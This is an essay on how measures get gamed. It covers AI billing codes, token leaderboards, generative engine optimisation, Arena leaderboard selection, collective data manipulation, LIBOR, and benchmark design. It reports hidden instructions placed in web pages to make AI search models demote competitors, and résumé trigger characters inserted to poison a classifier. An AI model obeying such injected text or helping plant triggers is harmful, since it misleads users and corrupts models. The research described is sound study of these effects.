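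A longer list of diagnoses is hard to interpret because it may be accurate or inflated. If a busy doctor treats a condition and forgets to write it down, AI can improve the record by adding it. But if AI adds a condition that the patient doesn't have, it raises the bill without improving the record.

In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They chose to study anaemia caused by blood loss after childbirth because it usually calls for a visible treatment, often a transfusion. They compared hospitals where use of this diagnosis grew by more than 30 percent with all the others.

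| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnosis, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0 percent | 12.3 percent |
| Transfusion, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Anaemia diagnosis, other hospitals | 7.9 percent | 8.2 percent |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1 percent | 1.1 percent |

Fuller records could explain about half of the increase. The fast-growing hospitals started far below the others and had probably been missing cases. But by 2025 they had overtaken the others by four percentage points, and better record-keeping alone doesn't easily explain that. (Grouping hospitals by their growth also exaggerates the contrast a little, because it picks out those that happened to have a low first figure and a high last one.)

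HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers, quotes the reply that doctors often treat this anaemia with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. That is a fair objection to the transfusion figures, but it doesn't explain the results of one insurer's audit of a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions in two years. In that audit, fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria. But the hospital system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the insurer had a financial interest in the result.

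The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker. It rests mainly on timing, because Wennberg and colleagues did not compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. They cite research showing that hospitals were already recording a growing number of severe cases in the 2010s, well before these tools. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes one hospital where recorded complexity rose by 6.7 percent after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent elsewhere in the state. It estimates that AI coding tools may account for about $663 million in hospital spending, but a single hospital is weak evidence.

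*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, a study at the University of California, San Francisco, followed 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Relative to the others, adopters saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 1.81 more relative value units, the points that American payers use to measure a doctor's work. Insurers denied the same share of claims from both groups.

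Part of the gain came from extra visits. The 0.80 extra visits a week were an increase of 2.8 percent, according to UCSF, which implies nearly 30 visits a week. Adopters also billed 0.04 more units per visit, or a little over one unit a week. So perhaps half or more of the gain came from billing more for each visit, though the margin of error is wide. Lead author A Jay Holmgren says it is still unclear whether the doctors provided more services or changed how they coded them. The doctors also chose whether to use the scribe. Equal denial rates show only that the notes satisfied insurers.

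Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found a larger shift but had no comparison group. At six health systems that had announced AI scribes, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. That period includes a 2021 change in the coding rules and years before most hospitals had AI scribes.

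Trilliant Health thinks fuller notes are a more likely explanation than fraud, because fraud would need some kind of conspiracy among doctors at unrelated health systems or among the companies that supply the tools. But bills can rise everywhere without a conspiracy when each hospital buys a tool for its own reasons and follows the rules as it understands them. One supplier advertises that its coding tool returns five dollars for every dollar spent, and another promises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician.

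PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) predicted that even accurate records could raise spending. Payers set their rates when doctors recorded less, as with Medicare Advantage. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that more intensive coding, with or without AI, caused about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

Hospitals dispute that AI is to blame. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims unsubstantiated and says they ignore other causes, such as an ageing population. Ageing could explain some of the overall increase, but hardly a threefold rise in one diagnosis among new mothers. Despite the public dispute, Axios reports that insurers and hospitals in a joint working group both accepted that coding had become more intensive as AI scribes spread, although good data for 2025 were still missing.

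Some insurers have responded by cutting payments or challenging more codes. A general payment cut also hurts hospitals that never changed their coding, just as Medicare's uniform cut to private plans' risk scores hurts plans that never changed theirs. The American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) describes hospitals buying AI to contest denied claims. If both sides keep buying better software, payments could stay much the same while both sides spend more on arguing about them.

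Banning the scribes would be a poor solution because they help doctors in ways unrelated to billing. Trilliant Health cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share reporting burnout fell from 52 to 39 percent after 30 days of using a scribe.

### Employees ranked by how much AI they use

Employers have also begun to measure how much their staff use AI, usually with software that counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Employees can now look busy without sitting at a desk, because an AI agent can raise the count by working through pointless tasks alone.

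Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their consumption on internal leaderboards, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026 the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that some employees were giving non-essential work to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for running AI agents, so that managers would see higher usage. Amazon said the figures would not affect performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper that "managers are looking at it" and that tracking created "perverse incentives", as NeuronFeed relays. Employees who suspected that managers used the figures had a reason to inflate them, even if managers didn't use them.

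At Meta, an employee rather than management built the ranking, a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" after the AI model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). The news site The Information broke the story in April 2026. In 30 days, Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. The Decoder reports that some people left agents running for hours to raise their totals, although every token costs the company money.

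These accounts rely on what a few employees told reporters, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the usage was padding. Heavy users may also have been doing useful work. A token count can't distinguish useful work from padding, since an agent that fixes a serious fault may use fewer tokens than one that keeps rewriting the same document.

Amazon later restricted the team statistics so that only employees and their managers could see them. This ended the public contest, but managers were the audience employees worried about most. Meta's leaderboard disappeared within days of the news reports. The notice that replaced it, quoted by Gizmodo, gave the sharing of its data outside the company as the reason and did not mention padding.

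## How do the people who are ranked change the ranking system?

Authors who rewrite web pages for a search engine can cause more distortion than employees who pad their token counts. The employees distort one number on one list, but the search engine also learns from the rewritten pages. It ranks pages by features that good pages tend to share, and authors copy the pages that do well. When developers next update the ranking, they work with pages that authors wrote to suit the previous version.

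Suppose there are 100 pages on a topic, and 10 of them open with a summary. Eight of those 10 are good, compared with 36 of the other 90, or 40 percent. The engine learns to favour summaries. Writers then add summaries to 60 more pages, 40 percent of which are good. Now 32 of the 70 pages with a summary are good, or 46 percent, compared with 40 percent of the pages without one. Pages with a summary used to be twice as likely to be good, and now they are only slightly more likely to be. No page got worse and nobody cheated, but the engine has lost one of its best clues. If it switches to another feature, writers will probably add that to their pages too.

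Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of getting pages to rank higher. AI search makes the effects of SEO easier to measure, because researchers can give a language model a fixed set of pages, rewrite some of them and compare the answers.

### Competing to be cited in AI answers

An AI search tool typically runs an ordinary search, passes the top pages to a language model, and shows the user an answer that cites some of them. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means rewriting a page so that the model cites it earlier or at greater length.

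People who sell generative engine optimization (GEO) often quote a gain of up to 40 percent. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, traces this figure to a 2024 experiment in which a model always received the same five pages for each question. Adding quotations to one page raised its share of the answer, measured with more weight on words near the top, from 19.3 to 27.2 percent. The five shares add up to 100 percent, so the other four pages lost what this one gained. The experiment doesn't show that a search engine would have found the page or that more people would have clicked on it.

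*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such techniques on shopping, games, books, news, debates and general web questions. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject gave a statistically significant gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best technique, a short guide for the model at the top of the page, moved a shopping product up 0.36 places on average. Putting the unedited product first in the list given to the model moved it up 2.77 places. Ordinary search ranking therefore still matters a great deal, because it can decide what the model reads first.

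They then increased the number of sellers using the same technique from one in ten to all ten. Early adopters gained, but the average gain shrank steadily towards zero as more sellers used it, partly because ten sellers can't all move up the same list.

A page can also lose visibility when its competitors optimise. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model five pages per question and rewrote between none and four of the target page's competitors, using a mixture of techniques. Unchanged target pages lost visibility as more competitors were rewritten. Once all four had been, even a target page rewritten with a single technique fell below the unoptimised baseline.

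In response, they built a better optimiser by training a small language model to read all five pages and choose a combination of techniques for the target page. When no competitor had optimised, this raised the page's share from 20.0 to 32.6 percent with one answering model and from 20.2 to 29.6 percent with another. It also held up best as more competitors optimised. But in the first case the other four pages are left with an average of 16.9 percent, so their owners have a reason to buy the same tool. If all five pages used it, their average share would be 20 percent.

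Some rewrites include hidden instructions for the model to rank a competitor lower. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier work which found that competing this way becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Website owners may have trouble telling whether these techniques work. Martinez describes a study that followed four AI search engines for 45 days. The lists of sources for the same question on different days overlapped by only about 34 to 42 percent, and lists from within 24 hours overlapped about as little. A citation the day after a page is rewritten is therefore very little evidence that the rewrite helped. The researchers suggested asking each question seven or eight times as a starting point. Across all 45 studies, Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page or on what users do next. The laboratory gains are real, but website owners may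 be copying one another's techniques on much weaker evidence than they think.

### The best of many tries

AI companies compete for places on leaderboards too. On Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

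*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the score of the one they chose. It reports 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

Publishing only the best score leads to the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because the highest score tends to be a lucky one even if all the versions are equally good. Here the luck depends on who happened to vote. Each score has a 93.3 percent chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors too high, so the chance that this is true of all ten is 0.933^10, or about 50 percent. The best of the ten is therefore at least 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time, and 1.54 standard errors too high on average.

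The last column below assumes a standard error of 11 points.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The 11 points come from a test that Singh and colleagues ran on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95 percent margins.

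Arena replied that the two scores don't differ meaningfully because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that sees both scores and publishes the higher one gains from a difference that is only noise.

Arena has a better argument about the size of the gain. It estimates about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and less with more votes. The simulation by Singh and colleagues is a poor guide to the real gain. Their paper reports an effect of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena also points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves.

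New votes after the release also reduce the excess. If a model enters with 3,000 votes and a score that is 11 points too high by luck, 3,000 new votes should cut the excess to about 5.5 points, and 9,000 new votes should cut it to under 3. If Arena counted only the new votes, the excess would disappear at once.

Fresh votes don't remove real differences between versions, though. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If voters really prefer the second, it will keep its lead, and a company that could test only one version might have released the first. Arena considers testing several versions a benefit because it helps companies find their best models.

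Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena says in its *FAQ* that it earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, among others. One of their disagreements is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9 percent of Arena's data, and Arena answered that open models had received 40.9 percent. Arena was including models whose weights anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. Singh and colleagues counted these separately, at 29.7 percent, which brings their total to 38.6 percent.

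### Too high without private testing

A leaderboard's top score can be too high even if every developer submits one model and hides nothing, because the model that ranks first is likely to be both good and lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the winning score is inflated on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. They repeatedly drew random samples of the problems, ranked all 173 entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they concluded that the two joint leaders' 79.2 percent was about 0.9 points too high. Thirteen entries were too close to separate with any confidence.

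This is large compared with the progress developers announce. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the new records may therefore have been due to luck, although the developers had done nothing wrong. Luck is likely to add more to the winning score when more developers enter similar models.

Testing similar versions of a model can also reduce how much the best score is inflated. Similar versions tend to get the same benchmark questions right, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores and leaves smaller differences between them. If the errors in any two versions' scores have a correlation of ρ, the average inflation of the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten scores is on average 1.09 standard errors too high, instead of 1.54.

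Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions can require the same correction as anywhere from 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders can't see the unpublished versions, so they can't know which number is right. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden tries a developer could have made before a lead stopped being convincing. The number of tries rarely mattered on another leaderboard, where 391 of the 394 leads they checked between neighboring models were too small to be convincing even if the developer had tried only once.

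### How Arena changed its rules

Before Singh and colleagues published their study, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version and promised to update its rules.

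By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was marking the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until it received enough new votes after the model's release. By April 2026, Arena required a company that wanted to list a model shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions were identical, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

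Singh and colleagues had asked for five changes. The right-hand column comes from a later version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Proposal | Arena's later rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Companies receive private results and can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several versions, as far as capacity allows |
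| Show all models to voters at fair rates | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| Name every model that Arena retires | A public list records them |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |

Arena uses fresh votes to correct for most of the luck in a selected version's score. Companies can still test many versions and release the one that Arena's voters like best.

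### When two groups change their data

Users can also try to change what an algorithm learns. When a group agrees to alter its own data to influence a model, researchers call this algorithmic collective action. For example, fans might give a little-known musician high ratings, or drivers might all decline badly paid orders.

One group can be very effective, but two may ruin each other's efforts without knowing it. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model that reads résumés and predicts a person's occupation. Members of each group inserted an unusual character after every 20 words of their résumés and labelled the résumés with an occupation the group had chosen. Each group wanted the model, after training on these résumés and many ordinary ones, to assign that occupation to any résumé containing the character.

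Each group could succeed almost 100 percent of the time when it acted alone. When both acted, success could drop to nearly 25 percent, even though they had chosen different characters and occupations. The tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, treated the two characters as identical, so the model received the same signal with two conflicting labels. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With another pair of characters, which occasionally appeared in ordinary résumés, the groups didn't clash, and they helped each other when the groups were small.

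This closely fits Manheim's definition of accidental steering. Both groups acted on purpose, but neither meant to block the other, and each hurt its own campaign by choosing a signal the other was also using.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to the highest or lowest possible score. Two groups helped each other when both promoted or both demoted different films. They hindered each other when one promoted and the other demoted, even though the researchers had built the groups around people with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

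### What a group can work out in advance

A group would like to know beforehand whether its plan will survive contact with other groups. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derived a minimum success rate. If the model fits its training data as well as possible, the formula simplifies to

success ≥ 1 − r × d × u/a − o × b/a

Here a is the group's share of all users, u is the share in no group, and b is the share in groups that want a different result. r is how often the signal occurs naturally, and d measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly ordinary data link the signal to some other result. The overlap, o, is how often other groups' altered data contain the same signal.

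If a group has 1 percent of users, its signal occurs naturally in 0.1 percent of the data, and d is at its worst value, 1, the group acting alone is guaranteed at least 1 − 0.001 × 99 = 90 percent success. Suppose a second group with 2 percent of users chooses a different result, and a quarter of its altered data happen to contain the first group's signal. The last term becomes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the guarantee drops to about 40 percent. If all of the second group's altered data contain the signal, as in the tokenizer case, there is no guarantee. But if the second group wants the same result, b is zero and the guarantee stays at 90 percent.

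*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended this to limited samples of data. Its main result can be illustrated with four equal groups that together make up 40 percent of users. If they use the same signal for the same purpose, they have the strength of one group with 40 percent. If their signals don't overlap, each has only the strength of its own 10 percent. If they use the same signal for different purposes, they all lose the guarantee.

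The 2026 paper also shows what a group can calculate when it knows little about the others:

- **Their combined effect on the signal.** The platform or a trusted third party could publish this total without revealing what any one group did. It gives the most accurate guarantee.
- **Only the plans they might follow.** The group can average over the possibilities. The result is an estimate and not a guarantee, and it will be too hopeful if the others chose a plan that conflicts more than average.
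- **Only their total size.** The group has to assume that everybody else opposes it. The guarantee is safe but often too low to be useful, and small groups that are in fact allies would never discover that they could succeed together.

Battiloro and colleagues compared the guarantees with the results of models that they trained on artificial data and on American census data. The guarantee held in 118 of 120 comparisons, but in more than a quarter of the set-ups the formula guaranteed nothing, so the results could hardly contradict it. The main calculations also assume that each group's members are a random sample of all users before they change their data. Fans of one musician, for example, are not a random sample. The paper shows how to correct for this, but the corrected guarantee is weaker.

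Knowing the other groups' plans might not have helped the résumé writers. Two groups that compared plans would have seen two different characters and concluded that their signals didn't overlap. They would also have needed to know how the tokenizer processed those characters, which a company may not disclose.

### Better, or just higher?

Producers who adapt to a ranking sometimes improve their work and sometimes improve only their position. One way to tell the difference is to imagine that everyone makes the same change, so that nobody moves up. Readers would still benefit if every page on a topic opened with a clear and accurate summary, but not if every page repeated the same keywords.

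By this check, the same GEO technique can be helpful or harmful. In the 2024 experiment that Martinez examines, adding statistics raised a page's share of the answer from 19.3 to 25.2 percent, but the researchers did not strictly require the added figures to be true. A technique's effect also varies by model. In tests by Sourirajan and colleagues, rewriting a page to give a balanced view lowered its share from 20.0 to 19.4 percent with one model and raised it from 20.2 to 21.0 percent with another. Their study and that of Puerto and colleagues measured how prominently the model used a page, so they can show that competitors cancel out one another's gains in visibility, but not whether the answers became more accurate.

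A company can learn from Arena's votes as well as use them to choose between finished models. Arena gives companies conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data might help by training a small model with and without it. The model won 23.5 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, when trained without Arena data, and 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of its training examples. Its results on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided those comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. The experiment does suggest that a model can become much better at one kind of test without becoming much better in general.

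Sometimes the score rewards the wrong change. Arena also rates AI agents on "steerability", which until September 2026 meant how well they fixed a mistake after a user corrected them. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could outscore one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that Arena now counts every turn it can judge, so an agent gets credit for being right the first time. Nobody has shown that a developer exploited the old rule, but a developer that trained its agents to maximise the score would have had no reason to prevent easily fixed mistakes.

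Collective action raises the same question. Battiloro and colleagues imagine a city that uses a text classifier to decide which neighbourhoods need shade, cooling centres or flood protection. Residents who document flooding give the classifier true information that it lacked. A group could also plant a meaningless character in its records, which adds no information about anyone's needs. The formulas are the same for both, because in each case a group edits its records and succeeds if the model learns the pattern.

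## How can a measure be designed to withstand many independent pushes?

The designer of a measure can't stop thousands of people from adjusting their data, but can influence how far each adjustment moves the result and how difficult or expensive it is to make. A design that stops one determined cheat may do nothing about a hundred people who each adjust their data slightly in the same direction.

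### Averages, medians and LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was for decades the most important interest rate in finance. It was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. In a survey each morning, every bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. An agent dropped roughly the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest, a method called a trimmed mean. A median goes further and keeps only the middle answer.

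On June 29, 2012, seven banks quoted 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 percent for three-month loans in Australian dollars. Because the panel was so small, the agent dropped only the highest and lowest quotes and averaged the other five, which gave 4.004 percent. If the lowest bank had quoted 10 percent instead, a plain average would have risen by 0.87 percentage points, but this trimmed mean would have risen by only 0.008 points, to 4.012 percent.

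The average would still have risen, even though the agent would have dropped the false quote. A false quote of 10 percent at the top would have moved the honest 4.03 into the average and pushed the honest 3.99 out at the bottom. In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) use the same day's quotes to show that a single bank can move a trimmed mean, contrary to common belief. The rise would have been only 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point.

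They then took each day's quotes from January 2005 to June 2012 and raised the lowest one, two or three to the level of the highest. The table gives the average effect in basis points, including for Euribor, a similar rate for loans in euros.

| Panel | Banks that push | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR (7 or 8 banks) | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
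| US dollar LIBOR (16 to 18 banks) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor (at least 37 banks) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The median does best in every case except when three banks out of seven or eight push together, and then it does worst. A median ignores how far out the extreme quotes are, but it moves when enough quotes shift from one side of it to the other, and four banks out of seven could set it to any value they chose.

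A larger panel helps a benchmark resist distortion whatever formula it uses, but it can also change what the benchmark measures. Each LIBOR panel bank estimated its own borrowing costs, so adding weaker banks would have mixed more credit risk into the rate. Euribor could use a larger panel more easily because its panel banks estimated costs for a hypothetical first-class bank.

Trimming also could not correct the rate when banks misreported in the same direction. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) describes two reasons banks had for misreporting. The first was that some traders wanted the rate to move because their bank held contracts tied to it. One in New York wrote that he "would like setting to be as low as possible". Traders at other banks might want the opposite on the same day, so their pushes could partly cancel out. The second was that banks wanted to look healthy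 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. LIBOR's administrator published each bank's quote under its name, and a high quote suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to it, so banks shared a reason to quote low.

Every bank on the panel could have this second motive at once, without any agreement between them and without caring what happens to LIBOR as a whole. No way of combining the quotes can remove an error that they all share. If all seven quotes are 0.20 points too low, the mean, the trimmed mean and the median are also 0.20 points too low.

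In 2012 the American futures regulator fined Barclays $200 million over LIBOR and Euribor, and UBS settled for $1.5 billion. By February 2017 the regulator had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating these and other benchmarks.

Even against a single manipulator, the best kind of average depends on how much manipulation costs. Suppose a benchmark is calculated from eleven prices, each $100, and someone wants to raise it to $101.

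| Cost of moving a price | Cheapest way to move the mean | Cheapest way to move the median |
|---|---|---|
| $10, however far it moves | One price by $11, for $10 | Six prices by $1, for $60 |
| The square of the distance in dollars | All eleven by $1, for $11 | Six prices by $1, for $6 |

The median is safer in the first row and the mean in the second. Hernando-Veciana (2025) proves in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* that this holds generally for the two extremes. When both kinds of cost matter, a trimmed mean is best, at least if all the prices start out equal. A mean should give more weight to prices that are harder to move.

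The first row resembles trading on a blockchain, where each transaction carries a fee whatever its size. This kind of benchmark can be tempting to attack. On the trading platform Mango Markets, one trader used $10 million to inflate the price of a token, borrowed over $116 million against it and then defaulted.

### Replacing opinions with trades

A bank that gives a false quote loses nothing unless somebody finds out, but a trader who moves a benchmark with a real trade loses money on that trade by buying too high or selling too low.

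Whether the manipulation is still profitable depends largely on how many trades the benchmark includes. Suppose the benchmark averages 100 loans, each of $100 million for three months, and a trader holds contracts that gain $2 million for every basis point it rises. Taking one of those loans at 10 basis points above the market rate costs the trader $25,000 in extra interest, but it raises the benchmark by a tenth of a basis point, which earns $200,000 on the contracts. If the benchmark averages 1,000 loans instead, the same loan earns only $20,000 on the contracts, which is less than the extra interest.

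This protection doesn't weaken as the number of traders grows, because it removes each trader's reason to push, which a trimmed mean does not do. But the protection fails if the traders work together. Ten traders with the same contracts would together gain $200,000 from each overpriced loan, so they would profit even with 1,000 loans in the average. Duffie and Dworczak's original analysis assumes no collusion. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021), also derives the only linear formula that withstands a particular form of collusion.

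Their original analysis also works out how much each trade should count. Very small trades should count for almost nothing, because anyone can afford to lose money on them. Some oil traders reportedly sold small amounts at a loss to push down a published price, then bought shiploads at the lower price. Larger trades should count for more, but only up to a point, because whoever makes the largest trades may have the most to gain from moving the benchmark.

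A cap on a trade's weight gives people a reason to split their trades. If the cap is $100 million, one trade of $500 million counts as $100 million, but five trades of $100 million count as $500 million. When the administrator can't detect or prevent this, Duffie and Dworczak find that the best linear formula is the volume-weighted average price, which weights every trade by its size, so splitting a trade doesn't change its total weight. They also find that the most accurate benchmark usually tolerates some manipulation, because weights that would deter all manipulation can make poor use of the information in honest trades.

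Administrators can also include trades from a longer period, as the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) suggests. This dilutes the effect of each manipulated trade, but the benchmark may be out of date in a fast-moving market.

LIBOR's administrators could not simply base the rate on actual trades, because banks had largely stopped making the loans that LIBOR described. Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR* reports that daily trading in three-month dollar contracts tied to LIBOR was about 1,000 times larger than trading in the underlying loans. A few small, well-timed loans could therefore have moved a rate based on them.

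The United States therefore moved to the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR, which comes from a different market, that of overnight loans backed by US government bonds. These loans amount to more than $1 trillion a day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes SOFR as the volume-weighted median of their interest rates, the rate at or below which half the money was lent. Banks stopped submitting dollar quotes for LIBOR after June 2023.

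SOFR is much harder to manipulate than LIBOR, but because its loans have collateral, it leaves out most of the risk that a bank will fail, which LIBOR was meant to include. Real trades can also push the rate in the same direction. In September 2019, companies needed cash for taxes just as investors had to pay for newly issued government bonds, and SOFR jumped from about 2.4 percent to 5.25 percent in a day. The rate accurately reflected what borrowers paid, but it was a very misleading guide to normal borrowing costs.

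### Relying less on a score that people can game

A college or lender usually can't replace an exam or a credit score with a measure that nobody can game, but it can give the score less weight. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this also reduces gaming.

In the simplest case, ability and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. If a college collects test scores before anything depends on them, one extra point of score means one extra point of ability, so the college gives the score a weight of 1. Applicants then start gaming, and when the college re-estimates the relationship from the new scores, it gets a weight of 0.5. The lower weight reduces gaming, so the next estimate is 0.8, which leads to more gaming and an estimate of 0.61. The estimates eventually settle at 0.68, where the weight the college uses matches the one it estimates from the resulting scores.

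The college could do better than that. If it uses a weight β, giving too little credit for real ability adds (1 − β)² to its average squared error. Giving credit for gaming adds β⁴, because both the amount of gaming and the credit for it grow with β.

| Weight on the score | Average squared error | Weight that the resulting data recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
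| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A weight of 1 is as bad as ignoring the score. The best weight is 0.59, below the 0.68 at which the estimates settle. At 0.68 the college already makes the best use of the scores it has, so a slightly lower weight barely worsens its estimates from those scores. The lower weight also makes all future scores less distorted, and this gain is larger than the loss.

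The college will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Once applicants have adjusted to that weight, the one that best fits the data is 0.74. An admissions officer who switches to 0.74 will cut the error to 0.26 for one year, but applicants will then game more and the error will rise to 0.37. The college therefore needs something that stops it from using its own best estimate, such as a law or a formula fixed for several years. Software that the college retrains every year on the latest applicants would slowly undo the policy without anyone deciding to. Where many lenders or colleges compete, none can hold the weight down alone, and Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to step in.

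The cut need not be drastic. When skill at gaming is unrelated to ability, the best weight is never less than about 79 percent of the weight at which the estimates settle. A weight below 1 is not always best, however. If the worst sellers are the best at gaming and gaming is mild, it mainly brings good and bad ratings closer together, and the buyer may need a weight above 1 to separate them again. And if a college values the skill that goes into preparing for a test, it can be better for the college to rely on the score more.

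### Tasks that nobody measures

Even an accurate measure can do harm by drawing effort away from work it doesn't cover. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this in 1991 using a worker who has several tasks. Suppose a call-centre worker spends 20 hours a week answering calls, which the employer counts, and 20 hours solving the callers' problems, which the employer doesn't count. Both are equally tiring. If the employer pays a bonus for each call, the worker may work 44 hours but spend them all answering calls, so the service gets worse despite the extra hours.

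In such cases, weak bonuses can be best even for a task that is easy to measure. Frankel and Kartik also recommend weaker rewards, but they do so to keep the score informative. That reason doesn't apply here, because the count of calls stays perfectly accurate.

Another answer is to use several metrics without combining them into one score, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recommend in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring, quality of work and integrity. Several measures are probably harder to game at once than one, but they give no figures on whether the lawyers' work improved.

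A single combined score can rise while something important gets worse. Suppose a hospital scores 70 for pneumonia survival and 70 for avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. If it prescribes antibiotics more freely, its survival score might rise to 80 and its antibiotic score fall to 64, which would raise the average from 70 to 72.

Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024), in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, ask how many scores an agency must publish so that a hospital can't improve its scores without improving on every underlying measure. The answer depends on how the measures move together. If death rates from COVID and pneumonia always rise and fall in step, publishing either one is enough. If survival and antibiotic use trade off against each other, the agency has to publish both. If a hundred measures can all move independently, it needs at least a hundred scores.

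A single number can meet a weaker standard. If a hospital reaches the highest possible score on a suitable weighted average of its measures, it can't improve one measure without worsening another. But it may have made some measures worse to get there.

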